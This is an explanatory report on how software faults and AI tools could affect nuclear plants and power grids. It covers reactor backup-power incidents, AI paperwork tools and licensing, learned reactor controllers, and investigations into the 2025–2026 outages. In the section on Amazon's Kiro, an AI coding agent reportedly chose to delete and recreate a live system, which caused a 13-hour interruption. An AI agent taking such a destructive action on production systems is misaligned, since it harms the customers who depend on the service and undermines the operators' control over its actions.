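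Since 1993, the NRC has required companies to analyse what would happen if a shared fault disabled the digital protection system during an accident. If the fault could prevent a safety function, they need a different way to perform that function. They also need displays and manual controls in the control room that don't depend on the same software.

In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners relaxed the policy to let companies use risk estimates to decide how much protection a shared fault requires. Some functions may therefore need no diverse automatic backup. The independent displays and manual controls remain the standard requirement, but a company may propose an alternative if the plant would be equally safe.

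The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had pressed for more flexibility. Those on its side of the dispute argue that requiring extra backups makes digital upgrades so expensive that plants keep their old analogue equipment. The National Research Council had already identified ageing as the main concern with that equipment. A backup can also activate when it shouldn't and cause the kind of disturbance it was meant to prevent.

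The argument against relaxing the rule is that a risk estimate needs a probability of software failure, which nobody can measure well. An optimistic guess could make a necessary backup look unnecessary. The industry's case seems reasonable for functions whose loss would leave operators hours to respond, but it is weaker for an emergency shutdown, where they may have seconds.

### From the grid to the reactor

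A software fault outside a nuclear plant can affect it. When a plant stops generating, it normally powers its cooling pumps from the grid. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators should start within about ten seconds.

If the diesels fail too, the plant is in a station blackout. Batteries can power the instruments and valves, typically for four to eight hours at US plants, and some reactors have pumps driven by the plant's own steam. Those pumps usually need battery power for their controls, so they may stop or run uncontrolled once the batteries are empty. After that, the water above the fuel boils away unless staff bring in portable pumps or restore power.

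Grid blackouts test this arrangement at many plants at once. A stalled alarm program in Ohio helped cause the August 2003 blackout, which shut down nine reactors in the United States and seven in Canada. Four more Canadian reactors disconnected from the grid but kept running at reduced power. Eight of the nine US reactors lost outside power, and diesel generators powered their cooling until it was restored. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, Spain's four running reactors shut down and also relied on diesel generators. None of these reactors suffered fuel damage.

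On 25 July 2006, Forsmark Unit 1 in Sweden lost its grid connection and nearly lost its backup power too. A short circuit during switchyard maintenance cut the reactor off from the main grid, and the voltage inside the plant briefly jumped to about 120% of normal. The plant had four separate emergency supplies, each with a diesel generator and battery-backed electronics. The surge switched off the electronics in two of them. Their diesels started but couldn't connect, because the controls needed power from those electronics.

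The other two diesels worked and provided enough power for cooling. Operators restored the two dead supplies by hand after about 22 minutes, during which some control room instruments were blank. Lars-Olov Höglund, a former manager at the plant's owner, Vattenfall, went too far when he said that only luck had prevented a meltdown, since two supplies were enough and operators could restore power manually. But all four supplies used the same type of electronics, and the surge could have switched them all off. Forsmark is probably the best real example of how badly chosen settings in ordinary automatic equipment could start a nuclear accident.

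Backup power did fail at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut off outside power, the three running reactors shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. Units 1 to 3 lost their diesel generators, and Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries. Unit 3's batteries survived but ran down by 13 March. The fuel melted in Unit 1 within hours of the flood and in Units 2 and 3 over the following days. One air-cooled diesel generator on higher ground survived and kept Units 5 and 6 safe.

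Flooding, not software, caused the accident, but automatic logic may have made it worse at Unit 1. That reactor had a cooling system that could run without pumps. Its valves were designed to close if their control power failed, because a power failure might mean that a pipe had broken. Japanese investigators concluded that this rule had probably closed the valves when the battery room flooded and the power failed, just when the reactor most needed the system.

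### Zaporizhzhia, 2022 to 2026

The war in Ukraine has tested the same backups for far longer. Military activity has repeatedly cut the power lines to the Zaporizhzhia plant, which has six reactors. In November 2025, *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores backup power supply for the first time* (Zhytniuk, 2025) reported that the plant had completely lost outside power ten times since 2022. By 25 November 2026, the total had risen by 18 to 28.

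Some of these losses were brief, such as one in April 2026 that lasted about an hour, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) statement carried by ReliefWeb (2026). But the plant also went without outside power for a month from 23 September 2025, and for 18 days from 20 August 2026, as World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) reported. When the 18-day outage ended, the whole site was drawing only 11 MW, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian power engineers restore external power supply to ZNPP via Ferosplavna-1 line*.

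Diesel fuel has become the main limit. *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), a page from the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, put the remaining supply at ten days during the August outage. The Russian outlet *The Insider* reports that, to save fuel, the plant has let only four of its roughly 20 diesel generators start automatically since 25 September, and that staff have to start the others.

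The 28th loss began at 05:28 on 25 November. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) says that staff soon shut down two of the four running diesels and stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. The coolant warmed slowly but stayed within its normal limits, so staff needed to run the pumps only occasionally. On 1 December the plant reported receiving 100 tonnes of diesel, its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). Engineers restored the last power line on 5 December, and the plant reconnected at 20:22, according to an IAEA statement published by the Greek outlet *Proto Thema*.

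| Event | State of the reactors | Time without outside power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout, eight US reactors | Just shut down from power | Hours | Diesels worked; no fuel damage |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1–3, 2011 | Just shut down from power | At least nine days | Backups failed; fuel melted |
| Zaporizhzhia, September–October 2025 | Shut down for about three years | One month | Diesels worked; no fuel damage |
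| Zaporizhzhia, August–September 2026 | Shut down for about four years | 18 days | Diesels worked; no fuel damage |
| Zaporizhzhia, November–December 2026 | Shut down for about four years | More than ten days | Diesels worked; no fuel damage |

Staff at Zaporizhzhia could switch off the pumps because the reactors have been shut down since 2022, and each core now probably produces well under 1 MW of heat. A reactor that had just been running would have given them far less time. But according to Energoatom, the Ukrainian company that owns the plant, IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned during the 2025 outage that the fuel could melt if the diesels also stopped and nobody restored power in time.

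### What would have to fail together

Leaving aside designs like Chernobyl's, a software fault could release a large amount of radiation from a reactor's fuel only if all of the following happened:

- The fault disturbs the reactor, breaks its cooling circuit or cuts off its power.
- The reactor fails to shut down, or it shuts down and then loses its cooling.
- The backup supplies and pumps stay out of action for longer than the water covers the fuel, and operators can't restore cooling by hand.
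- Radioactive material gets past the containment, through a leak, a rupture or a deliberate release of pressure.

These failures would be extremely unlikely to coincide if they were independent, but a single flaw, such as an incorrect setting shared by all the emergency power supplies, could cause several of them.

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five US plants, estimated how often faults inside a plant would damage the core. Its average estimate was about 1 in 25,000 per year for each reactor at Surry in Virginia and 1 in 220,000 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Most core damage would not lead to a large release, so the risk to the public is lower than these figures.

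The operating record is a reason for some caution about such figures. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At Surry's rate, about 0.8 cores would have been damaged in that time, but five reactors have had severe meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because it mixes very different designs and the Surry figure leaves out earthquakes and floods. But it shows how much risk an estimate can leave out when it covers only some of the causes.

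The NRC also estimates how close real events came to core damage. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Event Analysis* puts the probability of core damage at 1.5 in 100,000 for a 1988 scram at Hatch Unit 1, in which a backup cooling pump repeatedly shut itself off. This probability assumes that the event happened, so it can't be compared directly with a yearly rate.

These numbers don't help much with digital protection systems. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from thousands of similar pumps, but software doesn't wear out, and a bug may stay hidden until one unusual combination of measurements triggers it. Testing can supply some evidence, but to show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in $1/p$ demands, testers need about $3/p$ realistic tests in a row without a failure. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 tests, and the result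 holds only if the tests include the kinds of emergency the plant will face.

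## Where do nuclear plants use AI, and could it weaken safety indirectly?

US nuclear plants use AI mostly for paperwork, and none of the main tools is publicly described as having access to a reactor's controls. These tools could still weaken safety indirectly, because plants rely on paperwork to track defects and regulators rely on it to judge whether a reactor is safe. An error in the paperwork could contribute to an accident only if it got past several later checks and, usually, coincided with another fault.

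*IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI that year and most did, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*.

### What the tools do

The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). The startup Atomic Canyon developed it with three industry organisations and opened it to their member plants in August 2026, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). When an employee asks a question in ordinary language, the software finds relevant passages in regulations, technical reports and records of past equipment problems, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Atomic Canyon trained its own search models on more than 53 million pages from the NRC, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

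NIVA's next module will deal more directly with equipment. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes a troubleshooting assistant that will help staff plan what to do about degraded components. A bad plan could lead a technician to make the wrong repair, though the software couldn't make the repair itself.

Some plants also use general-purpose assistants. Southern Nuclear has built agents with Microsoft's Copilot, and Nuclear News' *AI at work* mentions thousands of documented uses, including maintenance planning.

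Other tools sort condition reports, which employees file whenever they notice a problem. The problems range from broken office chairs to leaks, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Nuclearn sells software that learns from a plant's past reports to decide how serious each new problem is and who should deal with it. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* says about half the US fleet are customers. In one case, Nuclearn's tools handled 87% of more than 38,000 reports automatically and saved over 5,600 hours of engineers' time.

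Those figures come from an investor, but the time saved, about 10 minutes a report, is plausible. The 87% may be unusually high, because Nuclearn's own *Backlogs are risk* bases its estimate of savings on automating about half of a plant's reports.

| Use | General-purpose language model? | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Document search (NIVA) | Specialised search, with a language model for the answers | Engineers and other staff |
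| Office and maintenance assistants (Copilot) | Yes | Planners and technicians |
| Sorting condition reports (Nuclearn) | No, in the design described in 2022 | Other software, then managers |
| Analysing ultrasonic inspections | No | Qualified analysts |
| Drafting licence applications | Yes, in at least some projects | Engineers, then the regulator |

### A defect report in the wrong pile

The sorter is the only tool in the table that can make a decision before any person has looked at it. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which Nuclearn wrote under contract, explains that the software gives each decision a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the report being sorted skips the committee that would normally assess it, and at one utility it goes straight to a review by managers. Reports with lower scores still go to the committee.

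Suppose a sorter handles 33,000 reports, about as many as in Nuclearn's case, and wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 as unimportant. That rate is an assumption, not a measurement. If later checks catch a fraction $c$ of the mistakes, the number that remain is

$$M = N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

where $N$ is the number of reports and $e$ is the error rate. The sorter misses 33 serious reports, and later checks must catch 32 of them, or 97%, to leave only one.

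| Assumed rate of wrong downgrades | Serious reports missed | Share later checks must catch to leave one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 | 97% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 16.5 | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 70% |

The middle row matches the 99.95% accuracy that SJF Ventures quotes for Nuclearn's tools, assuming every error is a downgrade. But overall accuracy can mislead when serious reports are rare. At one utility in EPRI's survey, serious reports made up less than 1% of about 410,000 reports. If 1% of the 33,000 reports were serious, a sorter that marked everything as unimportant would be 99% accurate and would miss all 330 serious ones, so a plant needs to know the error rate for serious reports alone.

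People who sort reports by hand also make mistakes. EPRI puts their accuracy at 95% to 99% for most decisions, based on anecdotal experience. At that rate, they would make 330 to 1,650 wrong decisions on the same reports, though many would be harmless, such as sending a report to the wrong team. The software may well make fewer errors in total, but its errors are more likely to follow a pattern. If it has learned to dismiss a certain kind of valve leak, it will do so every time, and staff may not notice that the leaks are becoming more common.

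The managers' review should catch a wrong downgrade first. If that review and a later audit each catch 80% of the mistakes, and they work independently, together they catch 96% and miss one or two of the 33 mistakes. They'll catch fewer if the managers trust the software's label, or if the auditors look for the same warning signs as the managers.

EPRI also recommends manually reviewing a random sample of the automated reports, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Checking 5% of the reports would give a plant about an 82% chance of finding at least one of the 33 mistakes. That would alert staff to a problem, but on average they would find only 5% of the mistakes. Routine equipment tests are a better last check. US plants typically start their emergency diesel generators every month, so a test should reveal a serious fault even if the sorter had dismissed the report about it.

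The choice of threshold matters too. EPRI calculates the most economical one as

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{cost of an error}}{\text{saving from automation} + \text{cost of an error}}$$

In EPRI's example, automating a report saves $100 and an error costs $2,400, so the plant should automate any decision with a confidence score of at least 96%. If an error cost $1 million, the threshold would be 99.99%. The cost of a missed safety defect is very hard to estimate, and EPRI warns that confidence scores are almost always somewhat wrong. It recommends starting with a much higher threshold than the formula suggests and keeping people in charge of the most critical reports.

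### A flaw missed in inspection data

Inspectors look for cracks in a reactor's metal by sending ultrasound through it and studying the echoes. The EPRI Journal (2025) describes AI that helps inspect the openings in the reactor's lid where tubes for the control rods pass through. Heat and pressure can crack the metal there, and analysts have to search large amounts of data for small signs of damage.

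The risk depends on whether the software adds to the analyst's work or replaces some of it. Suppose the software and the analyst each miss 5% of flaws, independently of each other. If the analyst examines everything and the software then checks for flaws the analyst overlooked, they miss 0.25%. If the software first discards data that looks normal and the analyst sees only the rest, they miss almost 10%. The second arrangement saves more time, so plants could be tempted to use it.

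Later checks include a second analyst, a visual search for leaks when the plant refuels, instruments that detect leaking coolant, and the next scheduled inspection. These can fail without any AI, as happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid from a cracked tube had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure. For years, staff had been replacing filters clogged with boric acid and rust without tracing the cause.

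The lining held. If it had burst, emergency cooling would have been the next barrier. The NRC later put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Davis-Besse is good evidence that misjudged reports and missed damage can bring a plant close to an accident. But a machine-learning system that connected the filter reports might have helped prevent the near-accident.

### An error in a safety analysis

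A company that wants to build a reactor has to show the regulator what could go wrong and how the design would handle it. In a demonstration early in 2026, the US Department of Energy used AI to turn an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The NRC, Microsoft and two national laboratories took part.

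Nuclear News describes the result as a proof of concept for one chapter of an application, which is narrower than "a licence application in a day" might suggest. According to fissionstack's *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, the tool was Gordian, from the startup Everstar, and the analysis was for a generic gas-cooled reactor. Engineers had already done the underlying safety analysis. FedScoop's article gives no error rate or checking time. At 15 minutes a page, a careful check would take one person 52 hours, which would still leave a large saving.

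Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist, and Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think this approach is dangerous. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), they argue that it rests on a misunderstanding of what licensing is for. Writing the documents forces the people responsible for a reactor to work out its hazards, compare designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. If software writes the explanation, a company may produce a convincing document but understand its plant less well.

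They also expect reviewers to miss errors. A language model could leave out a hazard or misread a radiation limit and still produce fluent, professional prose, and people tend to trust automated output too readily. Careful checking might take longer than writing the document from scratch. They cite a review by NASA researchers, who found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments, and an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%.

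Some of this evidence is dated. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and programming is a poor proxy for reactor licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but those 2024 models worked from memory, whereas a licensing tool can look up the source. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about understanding doesn't depend on error rates, though, and better models could even make the problem worse by giving engineers less reason to check the output.

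In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the US government to forbid generative AI in nuclear permitting altogether. Neither author opposes nuclear power. In the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI To Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra calls it safe "because we make it safe", through licensing and learning from mistakes.

Rian Bahran, a deputy assistant secretary at the Energy Department, took a different view in the department's announcement, reported by FedScoop. He said AI could transform the preparation of applications while "upholding the highest standards of safety and compliance". Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, said the agency's experts always check the output of its own AI tools. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets a document "between 70 and 90%" of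 the way to completion and that the expert remains responsible for it. He also said that faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures.

Nuclearn co-founder Jerrold Vincent makes a stronger claim in Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*. He says the company's AI "doesn't hallucinate" because it works from verified documents, and that users can trace each citation to its source. Traceable citations are useful, but a model can still misread a genuine document or overlook the relevant one. By contrast, the EPRI slides on NIVA label every screenshot as unverified output.

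A ban seems too broad, since it would treat formatting a table the same as arguing that a cooling system is adequate. A better rule might let AI draft text but require the company's engineers to do the safety analysis themselves and defend it to the NRC without AI. The company's review and then the NRC's should catch an error in the analysis. Both reviews will be weaker if the reviewers have too little time, or if they rely on AI models that miss the same kinds of errors as the one that wrote the text.

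### Could a learned system run a reactor?

The commercial case for automation is strongest for microreactors, which produce at most a few tens of megawatts. A remote mine or military base may not be able to afford a full crew of operators for such a small plant, so developers want software to do more of the crew's work.

Leo Tunkle, Majdi Radaideh and colleagues (2025) trained reinforcement-learning controllers on a simulated microreactor. The controllers matched the reactor's power to changing demand by turning drums around the core, which absorb more or fewer neutrons depending on their position. In short tests they tracked demand more closely than a conventional controller. Over 300 minutes the conventional controller was more accurate, but the learned controller stayed within 1% of the target despite having trained only on short runs. The learned controller also performed better with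 noisy measurements. The simulation treated the core as a single point, so it couldn't show whether one part of the fuel was overheating.

Tests on hardware have been more limited. In 2022 Idaho National Laboratory let software forecast temperatures and adjust the heating in a physical replica of a microreactor's cooling equipment. The replica used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The laboratory and Idaho State University later ran a machine-learning model alongside a research reactor with a maximum power of 5 watts. The model predicted the reactor's behaviour but did not control it.

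In the 1980s, John Bernard and colleagues at MIT used conventional software to adjust the power of the university's 5 MW research reactor, with the NRC's approval. A separate calculation allowed each move only if reversing a control rod's direction could still stop the power from rising past its target. The same kind of limit could restrain a machine-learned controller, and the reactor protection system would remain as a further barrier.

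A bigger test may come from Prometheus, a project by Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia that POWER describes as a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* describes the project more broadly, as a platform for designing, licensing and operating reactors, and reports that it has $60 million in federal money and will take three years.

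At an IAEA conference in December 2025, Bahran suggested that AI could reduce human intervention in running a plant to 5%, Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports. Khlaaf told 404 Media that this goal was "unheard of" in other safety-critical fields, which usually require meaningful human control. Guerra, who was in the audience, told 404 Media that small AI mistakes could cascade into serious accidents, or that people could lose the knowledge they need to respond. Loss of knowledge seems the more likely danger in a highly automated plant, because operators who rarely run the reactor would have to take over after something unusual had already gone wrong.

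### What regulators have accepted

Regulators have accepted AI as an aid to staff, but none appears to have let a machine-learning system control a power reactor. US rules have long required a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a reactor is running, which leaves little room for Bahran's 5%. However, the NRC has been developing more flexible rules for new designs.

In 2024 the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI, which recommend judging each use by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. A tool that sorts documents without review therefore needs more scrutiny than one that only searches them. The regulators also accept that engineers can't yet reliably estimate how likely an AI component is to fail, so the rest of the plant must be able to cope if it does.

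The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) takes a similar position. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, it treats AI strictly as a supervised aid, never as an autonomous system or a replacement for experts.

Regulators have overseen the paperwork tools less closely. EPRI reports that the first automated sorters, installed between 2017 and 2019, received minimal regulatory scrutiny, and that the NRC's early plans focused on AI that directly affects a plant. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that Atomic Canyon was voluntarily keeping the agency informed in 2025. Focusing first on AI that directly affects a plant is reasonable, but it could leave a gap in oversight where a sorter determines which defects people investigate.

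Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that the agency needs to understand what a company's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. The NRC plans to publish a new AI strategy within months. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (April 2026) reported that regulators and companies had practised on a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

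## Has AI already caused an infrastructure failure, and how would anyone know?

As of 5 December 2026, official investigators had not blamed a learned system for any of the best-documented blackouts or power plant accidents. They blamed ordinary software, fixed settings, bad rules and poor maintenance, and the investigation into the Iberian blackout doesn't support the claim that AI failed there. These findings cover only events that led to long public inquiries. Utilities and regulators also hold thousands of shorter reports on smaller events, and some of those could involve an AI error that nobody labelled as one.

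Outside the power industry, AI tools have contributed to at least two outages. People have also blamed AI for several others on much weaker evidence.

### The outages of November 2026

Three large failures in five days set off a public argument about AI and infrastructure. Microsoft's email and other online services failed on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States, and on 16 November JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments. None was a power failure, but they are a good test of how well anyone can tell whether AI caused a failure.

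On the evening of the 16th, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin was passing on a theory from a technology-industry contact he wouldn't name. The contact thought programs that write code and fix themselves could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated", which is hard to reconcile with a single cause.

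Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he had the same intuition and doubted that the organisations were being fully candid. He had made the underlying argument in March, in *A spate of outages, including incidents tied to the use of AI*. He argued that AI makes code easier to write but harder to maintain, so problems appear later. He cited a test of 18 AI coding agents on 100 codebases, in which the agents did badly at maintaining software over many months. Marcus granted that newer systems did better, and models have improved a lot since March. The test is a reason to expect some bugs in AI-written code, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote the code that failed in November.

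Microsoft has given the most detailed explanation. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, traced the failure to a July 2026 fix for the gateway servers that carry its services' traffic, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Under heavy load, the fix made parts of a server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer servers with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested on older ones. The defect did no harm for more than three months. Then, with about 14% of the servers already out of service, a routine switch moved traffic from Teams, the company's meeting software, onto the gateway that also served email.

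As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded them too, much as power lines fail in a cascade. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) puts the outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools in its post-incident report, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

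The FAA's explanation took longer. The agency first described a flood of data that had destabilised old equipment and disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 high-altitude control centres. On 30 November its contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, but the FAA had not yet confirmed this, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*.

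FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller account the next day. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was connecting a new router to a fibre-optic line without knowing the line was faulty. The router didn't configure properly, but the technician forced the change through. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* quotes Bedford as saying the event exposed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design.

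The suspicion was understandable because the FAA had installed some AI tools days before the failure. *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026) reported that the vendor, Air Space Intelligence, denied its technology was responsible. The vendor's denial is weak evidence on its own, but the router is enough to explain the failure without AI.

JPMorgan has said the least about its failure. In a statement in The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*, the bank blamed a bug in its own on-site systems, reported no evidence of a cyberattack, and didn't mention AI. Lichtenberg adds that an FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released that same Monday. Neither account explains how the bank wrote or tested the release, so an AI-written bug is easier to imagine here than at the FAA,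 but there is no evidence of one.

### Did AI cause the outages indirectly?

AI models have been finding security flaws very quickly, and companies have been rushing to patch them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of those patches caused failures. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and National Security Agency (NSA) sources had told Congress much the same. Tangermann's headline overstates the evidence, since the article describes failures caused by updates meant to keep out AI-assisted hackers.

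This theory fits the NSA's own outage that week, which TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) attributes to scheduled maintenance and security patches. It could also fit JPMorgan's software release. It fits the other two failures poorly, because Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's contractor was modernising a telephone-era network. Even where the theory is right, the AI that found the flaws was working properly, and people decided how fast to install the patches and how much to test them.

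The timing persuaded some people that the outages must be connected. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared vendor, update or dependency. TechRadar cites an analysis by Rohit Krishnan that found this was the worst run of outages since August 2013. But every 13-year period has a worst week, and journalists look harder for outages after the first few. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that a common cause seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. That still seems right, although the later findings on Microsoft and the FAA make a common cause less likely.

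### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

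Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer contacted it about the problem, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It has since required a second person to review changes to live systems.

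Both accounts can be true. The service would have stayed up either if Kiro had made a less drastic repair or if the engineer's permissions had been narrower, so each was a cause by the test used for blackouts. Amazon says another tool could have done the same damage, but that doesn't change Kiro's reported role in the outage.

A second dispute followed in March 2026. Futurism's *A Grim Truth Is Emerging in Employers' AI Experiments* cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's leaders had said "gen-AI assisted changes" may have contributed to outages at its online shop. Amazon replied that AI-written code had played no part. By its own account, though, an engineer in one of the outages had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", which understates the tool's role.

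Kiro isn't narrow AI, because an agent that can write and run software can do almost anything its permissions allow, even if coding is arguably a single kind of task. The case is better evidence about what happens when a company gives a general-purpose agent an engineer's access than about narrow systems such as forecasters or battery controllers.

### A narrow learned system that took down websites

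The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 was far larger, and it did involve a narrow learned system. Cloudflare relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites. It uses a machine-learning model to score every request on its network, and its customers use the scores to decide which bots to let in. The model relies on a file that lists the traits used for scoring, such as details of how a request was made.

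That day, a change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded a fixed limit of 200 traits, and the software that loaded it crashed instead of returning to the previous version. Because web traffic had to pass through that software, many sites showed error pages for hours. Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack*.

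In a later post, Cloudflare attributed the outage to "a failed rollout" of its machine-learning classifier. The model hadn't made a wrong prediction, though, and a list of hand-written rules loaded the same way could have caused the same crash. A count of learned-system failures could reasonably include or exclude this case, depending on whether the "system" includes the ordinary code around the model.

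The outage is probably the closest real parallel to Gartner's forecast, since a misconfigured AI component caused a very large failure with no attacker involved. For a grid, the lesson is mostly that the effect of a crash depends on where the component sits. Operators can use an older forecast if a demand forecaster crashes, but if every command to a fleet of batteries has to pass through a learned filter, a crash in the filter could stop all of them, however accurate its model is. Cloudflare says it now falls back on the last working configuration where it can.

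### What official reports record

The cause of a large blackout can be easy to miss, even though the blackout itself is obvious. The United States has several reporting systems for grid and nuclear events, but none of their standard cause categories seems to include AI.

| Report | Events covered | Categories for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy disturbance form (DOE-417) | Includes outages affecting more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more | Includes weather, equipment failure, operator action, cyber event and "other" |
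| NERC event analysis | Large disturbances, and some near misses such as a control room losing its monitoring | Includes design, equipment, human performance, management and training |
| NERC relay misoperation data | Relays that act when they shouldn't or fail to act when they should | Includes incorrect settings, logic errors and relay failure |
| NRC licensee event report | Includes reactor scrams and faults that could disable safety functions | Includes personnel error, design and defective procedures |

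All of these records except the relay data normally include a written account, where investigators can name a learned system if they know about it. The disturbance form is the least likely to help, because companies file the first version within hours. Nuclear reports are the most promising, because plants have 60 days to submit them and must explain why each component failed. But even a careful inquiry can fail to find the original cause, as happened with the network traffic at Browns Ferry in 2006.

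If an AI agent recommended a bad relay setting that later disconnected a healthy line, NERC's data would list only an incorrect setting. If a neural network underestimated demand and this led to load shedding, the disturbance form might show only a shortage of generation. Both entries would be accurate, but they couldn't be used to count AI failures because they wouldn't mention AI.

Investigators can trace code to an AI only if someone kept a record of its origin. Some coding tools label their changes in a project's history, but the label disappears if an engineer copies the code into another file. A relay setting is a number, which doesn't show whether a person or an AI chose it. According to The Decoder, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. An activity log may then show only the engineer's account, and investigators would need the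 agent's own logs or a witness to find out what the agent did.

Public databases also depend heavily on witnesses. The AI Incident Database might well have no entry on the Kiro case if Amazon's employees hadn't spoken to a newspaper. *Incident 1442* (2026) draws on five published reports, including Amazon's denial. The database created the entry months after the interruption, and its automatic classifier lists "AI" as the responsible party, which Amazon disputes.

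Grid investigators face the same difficulty with equipment they don't own. NERC learned of the dip-counting rule in Virginia's data centres only by asking their owners, and it might not have asked if the loss of load had been smaller.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose nobody had ever found a blackout caused by a learned system. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much reassurance that would give. If each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound:

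$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which also gives the number of tests needed for nuclear software. If learned systems had run for 500 system-years (say, 100 systems for five years each) without causing a blackout, the upper bound on the blackout rate would be 3/500, or 0.6% per system per year, which is about one blackout every 167 years for each system. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

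With a bound of 0.6% per system, a country with ten such systems could still have up to a 6% chance of a blackout each year. Gartner's forecast would have even odds of coming true if the yearly chance were only about 1.3% to 1.9% per country. Ruling out a 1.3% chance for the country with ten systems would take about 2,300 system-years without a failure.

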